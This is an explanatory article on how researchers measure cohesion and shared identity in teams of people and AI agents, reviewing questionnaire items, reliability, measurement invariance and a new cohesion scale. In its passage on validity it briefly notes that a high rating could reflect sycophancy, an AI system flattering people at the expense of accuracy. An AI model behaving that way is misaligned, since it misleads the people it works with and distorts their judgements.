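# Measuring cohesion and shared identity in teams of people and AI agents

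## What cohesion and shared identity mean when one member is an AI

A mixed team is a team of at least one person and at least one AI agent or robot who depend on each other to reach a common goal. Papers also call it a human-AI, human-agent or human-autonomy team. Companies now place AI agents in the chat channels and shared documents where people work. To study how such teams fare, researchers often borrow a method from the psychology of human teams and ask the human members how united the team feels (its cohesion) and how far they see the team as part of who they are (team identification). Both ideas come from research on all-human groups. Lakhmani, Neubauer and colleagues (2022), in *Cohesion in human–autonomy teams*, called cohesion with an autonomous teammate underexplored and expected it to differ from cohesion among people.

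Two analysts and an AI agent have twenty minutes to rank six suppliers for an emergency order. The agent reads the bids and posts a note on each, one analyst checks the prices, and the other judges who is likely to deliver on time. Researchers call the agent an AI teammate, whether or not the analysts would. Afterwards, both analysts agree with the statement "We work well together". An analyst who agrees might mean that she enjoyed the work and the company and would like to keep the team together, which is cohesion. She might mean that being on this team has become part of how she thinks of herself, which is team identification. She might mean that she would let the team handle a riskier order without checking everything, which is trust. Or she might mean that each note arrived when she needed it and nobody duplicated work, which is coordination.

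### Cohesion, identification, trust and coordination

Cohesion is the bond that makes members want to stay together and work together. UC San Diego's *Definitions of Team Constructs* (2023), a glossary of team research, distinguishes social cohesion, which is members' liking for one another and for the team's company, from task cohesion, which is their shared commitment to the team's task and goals. The analysts could be committed to getting the ranking right without wanting to eat lunch together, or they could be good friends who find the ranking boring.

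The difference between task and social cohesion can affect a team's results. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), a technical report on a testbed for such teams, describes an experiment in which some teams received training that brought members closer and others received training that put distance between them. The experimenters also offered extra credit to strengthen commitment to the task. Members did best by working hard on their own parts with few interruptions, so the experimenters expected task cohesion to help and thought social cohesion might get in the way.

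Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use an older division of cohesion into attraction to the other members, commitment to the task and pride in the group. They cite a meta-analysis in which each component had its own relation to performance. They also point out that cohesion helps performance and that good performance makes a team more cohesive. If the analysts fill in a questionnaire after learning that their ranking was right, some of the unity they report may be pleasure at the result.

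Team identification is more about how members see themselves than about the bond between them. A contractor may like her colleagues and work hard for the team's goal but feel that she belongs somewhere else. Her cohesion would be high and her identification low. The opposite would be true of a loyal employee of twenty years who cannot stand her current teammates.

Under the definition the UC San Diego glossary adopts, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. Team trust is the members' shared willingness to rely on the team as a whole, which is distinct from trust in any one member. The two analysts may rely on each other completely and still reread every bid the agent has summarised. Questions about trust and cohesion therefore need a clear referent, meaning the person,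 thing or group being asked about.

Coordination is the timing and fit of members' actions and messages. The glossary classes it as a process, something a team does, and lists cohesion, identification and trust as "affective emergent states", feelings and attitudes that develop in a team. An observer can study coordination from time-stamped messages without asking members how they feel. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes experiments on the control of a remotely piloted aircraft in which a synthetic teammate could exchange messages with two people in restricted natural language but did not anticipate what they would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed the work on each target. The people then picked up the synthetic teammate's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. That system was far simpler than current agents, but an agent that writes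 well can still send a message at the wrong moment or to the wrong person.

### Social identity theory

The usual account of team identification comes from social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and favour those they count as fellow members. *Linking Identity Leadership and Team Performance* quotes the psychologist Henri Tajfel's definition of social identity as the part of the self-concept that comes from knowing that one belongs to certain groups, together with the "emotional and value significance" of belonging. Identification is then the degree to which a person uses a membership to define herself.

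Much of the early evidence came from the "minimal group" experiments, which *Understanding and Improving Athlete Mental Health* summarises. Experimenters sorted participants into groups on arbitrary grounds and asked them to divide rewards, such as small sums of money, between their own group and the other one. Participants favoured their own group. They also tended to maximise its lead over the other group, even when this left their own group with less, much as if someone preferred £7 for their group and £1 for the other over £12 and £11. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, stressed that membership was anonymous and that the groups had no conflict of interest or history of hostility, so thinking of oneself as a member was enough to produce the favouritism.

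People may find it hard to identify with a team that includes a machine, because according to *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness*, they identify with a group to the extent that they think they resemble its members. But experiments suggest that people can treat robots as group members even when the resemblance is slight. *Our Robots, Our Team* describes earlier studies in which participants assigned unpleasant blasts of noise to human opponents to spare robots on their own side, though the robots had little more than a head and a pair of eyes. The same participants still favoured human teammates over robot teammates, so they did not treat the robots as equal members.

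*Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports four experiments with a competitive reaction-time game, in which the experimenters again assigned people to teams arbitrarily. Participants felt more empathy for teammates and more pleasure at opponents' misfortunes. This bias was as strong towards robots as towards humans, and it grew with how strongly a participant identified with the team. But both lines of work involved a rival group. Tajfel and Turner noted that competition between groups raises morale and cohesion within them, so these effects may be much weaker in an office team with no opponent.

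### What an AI member changes

A human colleague can feel left out, resent an unfair share of the work or take pride in the team's name, and the others know it. An AI teammate may not care whether it belongs. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) lists reciprocity, fairness and recognition among the expectations that human teammates bring, and argues that AI teammates offer steady availability without "the social fabric that binds human teams".

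In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company that had added a persistent, proactive agent to their chats and documents. One of them said of the agent, "it has no agency over you, it can't reject you". A question such as "Do the members of this team like one another?" has no obvious answer when one of the members is that agent. Questions about task cohesion are easier to answer because an agent can keep working towards the goal, but respondents still have to decide whether that counts as commitment.

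An AI teammate also lacks the continuity of a human one. Its developer can replace the underlying model without changing the name and picture in the chat. An organisation can also run copies of it in many teams at once. The company in Qadri and colleagues' study had separate instances in over 20 teams, each with its own memory. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams over five weeks with an agent that had no episodic memory (memory of particular past events) and whose configuration changed partway through. Cohesion normally develops as members get to know each other and work together. If the agent changes during a study, a rising cohesion score may reflect people's growing attachment to a name, or their relief at an upgrade.

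### Teammate or tool

People disagree about whether an AI agent is a member of the team. The National Academies committee considered a system a potential teammate if it takes on roles and responsibilities and works interdependently with the others. The committee did not think that calling a system a teammate implied that it was like a human, had equal standing with people or reduced human control. It compared human-AI teams to teams of people and animals, and advised against giving AI systems human-like features.

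Lyons and colleagues give a more psychological reason for using the word. A pilot treats an autopilot as part of the plane's controls because its behaviour is easy to predict and check. An autonomous drone flying as a wingman would have to make its own decisions, and the pilot would have to believe that it "will 'have his back'". They argue that relying on such a machine draws on habits of cooperation that people evolved for dealing with each other, and that designing for those habits can make joint work more fluent. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reserve "teaming" for close collaboration that also includes social bonding. They expect that treating AI as a team member will better respect employees' need to belong.

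The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Communications of the ACM that calling AI a "partner" anthropomorphizes it "and that's a mistake". He said that people's feelings have to be taken into account, whereas with an AI only the answers matter. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and sorted the teams into five types that had little in common beyond the presence of an AI. In one study, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide whom to let into a building, and in another, two people and an AI carried out aerial reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli could not find a clear way in the usual definitions to tell a teammate from a tool, apart from somebody's perception that the AI is a teammate.

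People differ widely in whether they see an AI as a teammate. About a third of the workers in a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe regarded the intelligent technology they used as a teammate. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI system and rate it from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 29. These surveys asked different people different questions about different technologies, and executives may well see agents differently from the staff who correct the agents' mistakes. But Qadri and colleagues found the same split among users of one agent in one company. One participant said, "My teammates are humans", while a team elsewhere gave the agent a name and female pronouns.

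Hoffmann and colleagues described the AI as a teammate to some participants and as a tool to others, but the wording made no significant difference to how participants saw it. Those who saw the AI as more of a teammate did report much higher cohesion. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) adds that people can see an agent as a teammate without feeling part of a team with it. This makes the word "we" ambiguous in a questionnaire, since two analysts are answering different questions if only one of them includes the agent.

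### What a rating is worth

Cohesion and identification scores come almost entirely from self-report, in which people rate their own feelings or perceptions. A team member may be the best source on whether she feels she belongs, but she is a weaker source on whether the team's messages arrived on time.

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results when measuring the same thing. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 74 and 67 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. Questionnaire researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to a scale's items correlate more strongly. Hoffmann and colleagues' cohesion items had an alpha of 0.92, which is high.

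A scale is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, and consistent results alone don't show that it does. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data, cohesion and teammate perception correlated at 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. One cohesion item was "I have a good relationship with the AI", and one teammate item was "The AI and I together form a social unit". Items this similar may correlate largely because they measure nearly the same thing. A high score could also reflect sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

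Measurement invariance means that the items work the same way in two groups or conditions. Suppose people in Oslo and Cairo rate how warm the day is from 1 to 7. Both cities may average 5 on days that differ by fifteen degrees, because "warm" means something different in each. A similar shift could occur with the item "Members of this team help each other". In an all-human team the item is about favours between colleagues, but in a mixed team it may be partly about software that responds whenever someone types its name. Until researchers have checked for such a shift, it is hard to interpret either a difference or a lack of difference between the averages for the two kinds of team.

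Researchers normally compute a team's score by averaging the human members' answers, leaving out the AI teammate. If one analyst gives cohesion 6 out of 7 and the other gives it 4, the team scores 5, the same as if both had answered 5. In a team of one person and one agent, the team score is therefore one person's opinion. Qadri and colleagues, drawing on Hughes and Habli's review, put nearly half of the research on AI teammates in a category built around such teams.

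## Questionnaires made for human teams

Researchers who want to measure cohesion or identification in a mixed team usually begin with an already tested questionnaire. This saves work and lets them compare their scores with published ones. Psychologists developed the best-known questionnaires with sports teams, office staff, students and large groups such as nations, and could assume that every member was a person.

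### Cohesion scales

Several later scales descend from the Group Environment Questionnaire, which Albert Carron, Neil Widmeyer and Lawrence Brawley published in 1985 for sports teams. The first chapter of its manual, *An Introduction to Group Cohesion in Sport*, sets out the theory behind it. The theory separates a member's view of the team as a whole (group integration) from whatever draws that member personally to the team (individual attraction to the group). Both have a task side and a social side, so the questionnaire has four subscales. The manual gives a sample item for each:

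- Task side of group integration: "Our team is united in trying to reach its goals for performance"
- Social side of group integration: "Members of our team do not stick together outside of practices and games"
- Task side of individual attraction: "I do not like the style of play on this team"
- Social side of individual attraction: "Some of my best friends are on this team"

The full questionnaire has 18 items, with four or five in each subscale. Respondents answer on a nine-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". According to *Does the League Table Lie?*, which describes the questionnaire while validating a measure of sports performance, agreeing lowers the cohesion score on 12 of the 18 items. Someone who strongly agreed with every item would average 3.7 out of 9. The original alphas were modest, ranging from 0.64 for the social attraction subscale to 0.76 for social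 group integration.

The manual also describes the intended kind of group as one whose members, among other things, like one another, share a common fate and see themselves as a group. An AI teammate may meet none of these conditions. The manual's authors assume that members grow into a group and form beliefs about it, and that these beliefs are a reasonable guide to how united it is. The two analysts ranking suppliers had only twenty minutes to become a group and form such beliefs.

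Offices don't have practices, games or an off season, so researchers had to adapt the questionnaire for work. In *The measurement of cohesion in work teams*, Carless and De Paola (2000) gave a work version to 120 employees of an Australian public sector organisation. They tested four models of how the items might group together, but none fitted the answers. They then revised the scale to ten items. *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2024) lists all ten: four about task cohesion, four about social cohesion and two about individual attraction to the group.

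The task items include the one about being united, unchanged from the sports version, and "I'm unhappy with my team's level of commitment to the task", where agreement lowers the score. All four social items are about free time, for example "Our team members rarely party together". The attraction items are about having best friends in the team and whether the team is "one of the most important social groups to which I belong". So six of the ten items are about friendship or life outside work.

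Suppose an analyst has never met her colleagues outside work but thinks they are fully committed to the job. On a seven-point scale, with negative items reversed, she scores 6 on each of the four task items and 1 on each of the other six. Her task cohesion is 6, but her average across all ten items is 3, below the midpoint. A researcher who reported only the average would make a well-organised team look rather disunited.

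Chang and Bordia (2001), in *A Multi-Dimensional Approach to the Group Cohesion–Group Performance Relationship*, adapted the sports questionnaire for 80 students who worked in groups of three or four on a five-week project. They used only the nine group integration items and reworded one about spending the off season together to refer to time outside work hours. They dropped an item on conflicting aspirations because it seemed less relevant to students, and another because it lowered the reliability of the social subscale. The four remaining task items had an alpha of 0.62 in the second week and 0.60 in the fifth.

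A researcher who deletes half of a short subscale because the items don't suit an AI teammate may be left with something too unreliable to use. Alpha depends on both the number of items and how strongly they correlate. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Four items with an alpha of 0.62 have an average correlation of about 0.29, and two items that correlated at this level would have an alpha of only about 0.45.

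Psychologists have not settled how many kinds of cohesion these items measure. Chang and Bordia report that the few studies outside sport generally support the distinction between task and social cohesion, but not the one between the individual and the group. Carron and Brawley replied to Carless and De Paola that work groups are changeable, and that researchers should choose a model of cohesion that suits their kind of group and pilot the items first. This advice seems good for mixed teams too, since they differ from office teams at least as much as office teams differ from sports teams.

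Bollen and Hoyle (1990), in *Perceived cohesion*, focused more on each member's sense of their own tie to the team than on the team as a whole. They divided this into a sense of belonging and feelings of morale, and their Perceived Cohesion Scale has three items for each. As worded in McGraw Hill's textbook exercise *Consider This 8.3*, the belonging items include "I see myself as part of this group", and the morale items include "I am happy to be part of this group". Respondents answer on a seven-point scale.

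Bollen and Hoyle tested the scale on random samples of students at a small college known for its school spirit and of residents of a midsized city. The students scored significantly higher, as the researchers had expected, which is some evidence of validity. But belonging and morale correlated at over 0.90 in both samples. With a correlation that high, few people score high on one and low on the other, so separate scores add little.

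The Perceived Cohesion Scale is easier to use with a short-lived team than the ten-item scale because none of its items are about friendship or free time. It also has no items about the task, so an analyst who enjoyed being on the team but thought the ranking was hopeless could get the maximum score. A respondent who agrees with everything could too, since all six items are positive.

Researchers often change the wording of the scale, sometimes in ways that affect what it measures. The textbook version has "I am content to be part of this group", while the version James Madison University (2026) uses to survey its students has "I am enthusiastic about JMU", and enthusiasm is a much stronger feeling than contentment. The university also uses nine points instead of seven, so raw averages from the two versions shouldn't be compared. In *Social network diagnostics*, a study of a health programme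 called GROW, the belonging items are about "my GROW group" and the morale items are about GROW itself, so a participant could love the programme but feel out of place in her group. The equivalent mistake in a mixed team would be to write "this team" in some items and "working with the agent" in others, and then average them.

### Identification scales

The belonging items are close to measures of team identification. "I see myself as part of this group" could appear on either a cohesion or an identification questionnaire. Identification scales also measure whether membership affects how people think of themselves.

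Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth measured identification with an organisation by asking people how they react to its successes and setbacks. Their six items, published in 1992 in a study of college alumni, include "This school's successes are my successes". Others are about whether criticism of the school feels like a personal insult and whether the respondent usually says "we" when talking about it. Respondents answer on a five-point scale. None of the other scales measures this personal stake in the group's reputation, but the items only suit a group that has one. For example, one item is about feeling embarrassed by a critical story in the media, which won't cover a team of two analysts and an agent who ranked six suppliers.

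Colin Wayne Leach and colleagues (2008) argued that identification has several parts that can vary separately. Their scale measures five components with 14 items, each rated from 1 to 7. Three components make up what they call self-investment. Solidarity is the bond a person feels with the group, satisfaction is how glad she is to belong to it, and centrality is how important it is to her sense of who she is. The other two components are about resemblance. Individual self-stereotyping is how similar she is to the typical member, and in-group homogeneity is how similar the members are to each other. Of these scales, only this one could show, for instance, that adding an agent left people just as glad to be on the team but made them feel less like its other members.

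At the other extreme, Tom Postmes, Alexander Haslam and Lise Jans (2013) proposed a single item, "I identify with my group", rated on a seven-point scale. They argued that identification is uniform enough to measure with one item, although one item is normally a poor measure of anything complicated, and they presented evidence that the answers are reasonably stable over time. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a single item can summarise five components well without showing which of them has changed. The single item's main advantage is that a researcher can repeat it several times in one session.

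Researchers also use scales of intermediate length. *Does Fair Coach Behavior Predict the Quality of Athlete Leadership*, a study of Belgian volleyball and basketball players, uses five items such as "I strongly identify with this team". It adapts them from a scale for sports fans, replacing "my old club" with "this team", and reports an alpha of 0.91. Changing the referent was harmless there because the club and the team are both groups of people.

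Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan (1992) used pictures instead of sentences in their Inclusion of Other in the Self scale. Each picture has one circle for the respondent and one for another person. *Beyond the huddle*, a comparison of rugby, soccer and basketball players, describes the seven pictures, which run from complete separation to almost complete overlap. Respondents choose the one that best fits the relationship. The scale measures closeness to one other party, which neither the cohesion scales nor the other identification scales isolate. A related measure in *Large-Group One-Session Treatment*, a study of group therapy for fear of heights, has four outer circles for the group and one in the middle for the respondent, at six degrees of closeness. An analyst could easily choose one picture for herself and the agent and another for herself and the team, but it is harder to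 say what she means by overlapping with an agent, and her choice of picture doesn't explain it.

### Testing the items on an AI teammate

Of nine items from these scales, some still work as written when one team member is an AI, some need a new referent, and some no longer make sense.

| Item | Scale | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| "I see myself as part of this group" | Perceived Cohesion Scale | Carries over |
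| "I identify with my group" | Postmes and colleagues' single item | Carries over |
| The team "does not give me enough opportunities" to improve my own performance | Ten-item work scale | Carries over, but the reason for a low score may be new |
| "Our team is united in trying to reach its goals for performance" | Group Environment Questionnaire; ten-item work scale | Needs a new referent: name who is in the team |
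| "I'm unhappy with my team's level of commitment to the task" | Ten-item work scale | Needs a new referent: ask about the people and the agent separately |
| Members have a lot in common with each other | Leach and colleagues' scale | Needs a new referent: the human members |
| "Our team would like to spend time together outside of work hours" | Ten-item work scale | Absurd |
| "Our team members rarely party together" | Ten-item work scale | Absurd |
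| "Some of my best friends are in this team" | Ten-item work scale (the sports version is nearly identical) | Absurd if the team is one person and one agent |

The first two items can also be used in teams with an AI agent because they concern the respondent's own tie to the team, so she can answer them without deciding whether the agent has feelings. She still needs to know whether "group" includes the agent, which the instructions can state in one sentence.

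The item on opportunities to improve also makes sense, but a mixed team could score badly on it for a reason its authors did not have in mind. The sports questionnaire has a similar item, which *Subjective Exercise Experience and Group Cohesion among Chinese Participating in Square Dance* quotes as "I am not happy with the amount of playing time I get". A footballer who says this is usually complaining about the coach. An analyst might say something similar if the agent reads all the bids and leaves her to check the prices. She would be complaining about how the organisation has divided the work, but her answer would still lower her task cohesion score.

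Items about commitment and unity are the most promising to adapt to a new referent. Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023) considered task cohesion perhaps the easiest kind to apply to intelligent agents, because people and agents need joint goals to work together at all (*Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*). They doubted that pride in the group would matter much, particularly as autonomous systems become common and confer less status. But a single rating of "my team's level of commitment" can't describe both the agent and the analysts if the agent keeps working until someone stops it while the analysts lose interest because it is doing everything.

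Sports researchers have already found a way round this. In *Assessing athlete leadership and cohesion using a social network analysis approach*, athletes rated from 1 to 5 how united they felt with each teammate, first in pursuing the team's goals and then in maintaining good social relationships. An analyst could rate her colleague and the agent in the same way. The researcher would then see whether a high average came from her bond with the colleague, her bond with the agent, or both. The task question works for either, while the social question is still odd for the agent, but with separate ratings this no longer affects the score for the human colleague.

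The absurd items can push a score in either direction, which does more damage than adding noise. An analyst who thinks about the agent will probably agree that the members of her team rarely party together, which counts as low cohesion. Another item on the ten-item scale asks whether members "would rather go out on their own" than meet up as a group. She may strongly disagree, since the agent has no wish to go out at all, and this counts as high cohesion. A researcher who saw only the average would not notice that the same fact about the agent had lowered the score on one item and raised it on the other.

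Some of these items are worth keeping if the researcher rewrites them to be about people. For example, "The people on this team would like to spend time together outside of work hours" could help show whether colleagues become less close after an agent takes over the jobs they used to talk about. The researcher should report the answers as a measure of cohesion among the human members only. The item doesn't apply to a team of one person and one agent, because that person has no human teammates.

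Disagreement between members' answers can reveal that an item's referent is unclear. Asiala and McCarthy describe a study in which Carron and colleagues calculated how closely members of the same sports team agreed. Agreement was highest on the group integration items and lowest on social attraction to the group. This makes sense, because two players describe the same team but may have different friends in it. In a mixed team, low agreement is therefore more likely to signal a problem on a group integration item than on a social attraction item, because it may mean that some members count the agent as part of the team and others do not.

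### A review for a human-AI testbed

Asiala and McCarthy reviewed these questionnaires because their company, Sonalysts, wanted surveys for a testbed it was planning, a simulated task for studying teams of people and AI. They compared five measures of cohesion on whether the items were publicly available, how good the evidence for reliability and validity was, and how well the wording suited the task and the participants.

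They recommended only the ten-item work scale. They classed the original Group Environment Questionnaire and Chang and Bordia's version as "suitable, not recommended", because the first was worded too specifically for sport and the second for a particular project. They rejected a three-item scale about equal contributions, a good atmosphere and participative decisions because it treats cohesion as a single thing. They also rejected the questions from the extra-credit experiment, which were written to check that the training had worked and were never tested as a scale. Separately, they recommended a newer questionnaire about how much like a teammate an agent seems.

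The review is useful for ruling out questionnaires, but its case for the ten-item scale is weaker than its verdict suggests. Asiala and McCarthy call the items reasonably broad and name one drawback, which is that the questions assume people work in the same place. They also note that Carless and De Paola did not assess the scale's reliability. A larger problem for mixed teams is that six of the ten items are about friends and free time, including parties, which an agent can't attend wherever the team works. The four task items deserve the recommendation more than the whole scale does.

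One of the rejected measures might also be worth reconsidering. In the extra-credit experiment, participants rated their group on 11-point scales between pairs of adjectives, such as cold and warm or undependable and dependable. People can apply most of these words to an agent without imagining that it has a social life. But Asiala and McCarthy's objection still holds, and researchers would have to test the pairs before relying on them.

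### When people have no team to rate

Respondents sometimes deal with an unsuitable item by skipping it. This seems to have happened when Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, studied how the autonomy of agents affects the people who work with them. They analysed data from 41 participants, each of whom worked with four simulated drones to find soldiers along several desert routes and pick a safe one for a convoy. Every participant flew four missions of five minutes, with a different level of autonomy in each:

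- In the manual condition, the drones photographed possible targets and the participant decided whether each was friendly, neutral or an enemy.
- In the advice condition, the drones also suggested an answer.
- In the consent condition, the drones selected an answer and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- In the veto condition, the drones classified the targets themselves, and the participant could overrule them afterwards.

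After each mission, participants rated how far the team's members "actively work to coordinate our activities with one another", from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a very great extent"). This single item on coordination came from a questionnaire for human teams. Between 10 and 20% of the answers were missing in each condition, or roughly four to eight people out of 41, a problem that no other question in the study had.

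Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants may have been unable to rate coordination because they didn't feel there was any, that the drones may still have seemed more like tools than teammates, and that a single item may have been a poor measure. The data don't show which explanation is right, since nobody asked the participants why they had left the question blank. But participants had no difficulty rating how effective "your team" had been in completing the mission, so the word "team" alone probably wasn't the problem. The problem may have been the phrase "with one another", which implies that the participant and the drones were adjusting to each other.

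The average coordination ratings ranged only from 3.21 to 3.38 across conditions, but these averages leave out everyone who skipped the question. If 33 people gave an average of 3.3 and the other eight would have chosen 1 if required to answer, the average for all 41 would have been about 2.9. Nobody knows what the eight would have chosen, but people who see no coordination are unlikely to be a random sample of the participants.

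Missing answers can also distort a comparison between two agents. If a more talkative agent persuaded some of the doubters that there was a little coordination, they might start to answer the question and choose 2. The average would then fall even though their sense of being in a team had grown. To guard against this, a researcher can offer "does not apply" as an answer and report how many people chose it in each condition. It also helps to ask a few of them why.

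### Choosing a scale

The researcher should start from the claim that the study is meant to support and pick the scale whose items are about that claim:

- To find out if the team is committed to a common goal, use the four task items of the ten-item work scale. Ask about the people and the agent separately, and don't add in the social items.
- To find out if an agent has changed how colleagues get on, use the social items with the human members as the referent. The team should have at least two people in it and have existed for long enough to have a social life.
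- To find out if people feel that they belong, use the Perceived Cohesion Scale with "this team" in every item, and report one score.
- To find out if membership has become part of how people see themselves, use Leach and colleagues' scale when it matters which part of identification changes. Use the single item by Postmes and colleagues when time is short or the question has to be repeated. Mael and Ashforth's items suit a team with a name that outsiders can praise or criticise.
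- To find out how close a person feels to the agent itself, use the overlapping circles, with a second picture for a human colleague as a comparison.

If two scales fit the question equally well, the one that needs less rewriting is better, because the published evidence on reliability and validity applies only to the original wording.

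## Questionnaires made for mixed teams

Rewriting questionnaires made for human teams has limits, because they have no items on some features of a mixed team, such as whether an agent's skills make up for what its human colleagues can't do. Neubauer and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, therefore tried to build a cohesion scale for teams that include robots or software agents. They recommend nine items, and their findings about the items that failed are at least as useful. Other researchers have written scales for how cooperative an AI agent seems, whether working with it feels like being in a team, and how much like a teammate it is.

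### From 134 items to 82

Neubauer and colleagues began with 134 items, most of which they adapted from scales for human teams. The items covered commitment to the task, the structure of the group (such as its norms and leaders) and the bonds between members (such as liking, belonging and morale). They also added items on complementarity (how well members' different skills make up for one another's weaknesses) and resilience (the team's ability to withstand setbacks and learn from them).

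They sent the items to 11 experts on cohesion or human-autonomy teams. Each expert gave every item a 0 ("should not be included in the scale"), a 1 ("important") or a 2 ("extremely important"). To decide which items to keep, the researchers used the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. If *n* out of *N* experts give an item the top rating, its ratio is:

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

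The ratio is 1 if all the experts choose the top rating, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.59, so an item needed top ratings from at least nine of the 11 experts. With 11 experts, *N*/2 is 5.5, so nine top ratings give 3.5/5.5, or 0.64, while eight give 2.5/5.5, or 0.45.

The cut-off is this high to make agreement by chance unlikely. If each expert decided by coin toss whether to give the top rating, eight or more would give it about 11% of the time, and nine or more about 3% of the time.

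The experts' ratings left 82 items. The ratio is the same whether an expert rates an item 1 or 0, so an item that all 11 experts considered important, but not extremely important, would score −1, the same as an item they all wanted to drop. Experts are better at judging whether an item is relevant than whether respondents can answer it. One of the 82 items was "Human and autonomous team members care about what happens to each other", which respondents can't answer without deciding whether a machine cares about anything.

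### Cadets and cartoon robots

Neubauer and colleagues then tested the items on 294 cadets at the US Military Academy. The pandemic ruled out a laboratory study, and the researchers thought real human-autonomy teams were still too rare to study, so the cadets watched clips from the animated television series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* online. The researchers had chosen 18 clips of humans and robots working together, some in cohesive teams and others in teams with little cohesion.

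The cadets also read short scenarios in which they had to imagine being on such a team. After each clip, they rated the team on the new items for the kind of cohesion the clip illustrated and on the ten-item work scale, which the researchers used as a benchmark.

Each cadet answered the 82 new items twice and the ten older ones 18 times, or 344 ratings in up to an hour and a half. Many cadets probably stopped paying attention. Nearly a quarter of them rated the teams with little cohesion at least as highly as the cohesive ones, and the researchers kept their answers in the data.

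Cadets who reported more negative feelings before the study gave the cohesive teams higher ratings (a correlation of 0.36), which is another reason for caution. Those who reported more positive feelings also gave higher ratings, but the correlation was weaker (0.13). It is more likely that some cadets tended to pick high numbers on any questionnaire than that a bad mood made a cartoon team look more united.

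The published three-part structure of the ten-item work scale did not fit the cadets' answers on any of the 18 occasions. The researchers removed both attraction items, one task item and one social item, and the remaining six items fitted acceptably on 16 occasions.

The task item they removed was "Our team is united in trying to reach its goals for performance". Anyone who uses the scale's four task items in a mixed team should therefore check that this one belongs with the other three before averaging all four. But the clips may partly explain the scale's poor results, since the cadets couldn't tell from them how often the characters partied together.

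### Three levels of invariance

Neubauer and colleagues also tested measurement invariance, in this case whether the items worked the same way for cohesive teams as for teams with little cohesion. The usual test assumes that a person's answer to an item, *x*, depends on the thing being measured, *η* (morale, for example):

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

The loading, *λ*, is how much the answer changes when morale changes by one unit. The intercept, *τ*, is the answer to expect when morale is zero, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

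- **Configural invariance** means that the same items group together in both conditions.
- **Metric invariance** means that each item also has the same loading in both conditions, so a given change in morale changes the answers by the same amount.
- **Scalar invariance** means that each item also has the same intercept, so people who perceive the same morale give the same answer on average.

Researchers need scalar invariance to compare averages. Suppose an item has a loading of 1 in both conditions, but an intercept of 1 for cohesive teams and 2 for the others. If a rater sees a morale of 4 in a team of each kind, she will answer 5 for the cohesive team and 6 for the other one. The averages will differ even though the morale is the same.

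The belonging items failed at the configural level. The new items on task commitment and on liking the team passed at that level but failed at the metric level. For the liking items, chi-square (a measure of how badly a model fits) was 6.6 when the researchers let the loadings differ and 44.9 when they required the loadings to be equal. The same increase in liking therefore seems to have changed the answers by different amounts for the two kinds of team.

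The reliability scores were high and did not reveal this problem. The researchers measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which is similar to Cronbach's alpha but allows some items to be better indicators than others. The three liking items had an omega of 0.95 for both kinds of team.

The items' wording may explain some of the failures. One of the liking items was "I enjoyed interacting with this team", although the cadets had not interacted with anyone. One of the belonging items was "I feel that I am a member of this team". Some cadets may have answered as imaginary members and others as outside observers. They may also have found it easier to imagine being in a team that got on well.

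The complementarity and morale items passed at all three levels, so the researchers could compare their averages. The cadets rated the teams with little cohesion 1.4 standard deviations lower on complementarity and 1.6 lower on morale. These differences are large, but the clips were chosen to be very different.

### How good are the nine items?

Neubauer and colleagues recommend nine items:

- **Complementarity (four items):** members' skills work well together; teammates rely on me for skills they lack; the autonomous teammate's skills "complement me in things I am not good at"; "The other members and I compensate for each other's weaknesses".
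- **Morale (three items, where agreement lowers the score):** my feelings about working with the human and autonomous members were negative; "I am unhappy with the level of shared awareness within my team"; "I do not like how human and autonomous team members work together".
- **Leadership (one item):** "Leaders understand the capabilities of this team".
- **Perceived efficacy, or belief in what the team can do (one item):** "The team learns from challenges they face".

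The evidence is best for the morale items. The researchers' stated rule is that an item fails if chi-square rises significantly when they add a level of invariance, but in practice they mostly checked whether the stricter model still fitted acceptably overall. Their published figures show that morale passes the stated rule, because chi-square rose by 3.0 at the metric level and 0.4 at the scalar level, well below the thresholds of 7.8 and 6.0 for a significant rise. Complementarity has acceptable overall fit but narrowly fails that rule, with rises of 10.4 and 12.9 against thresholds of 9.5 and 12.6.

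Only one leadership item reached metric invariance, so the researchers tested only that item's intercept. They required the intercept to be equal for both kinds of team but let the average leadership score differ between them. With a single item, freeing the average cancels out the constraint on the intercept, so the test could not fail. The unchanged chi-square (14.221) is therefore not evidence of scalar invariance.

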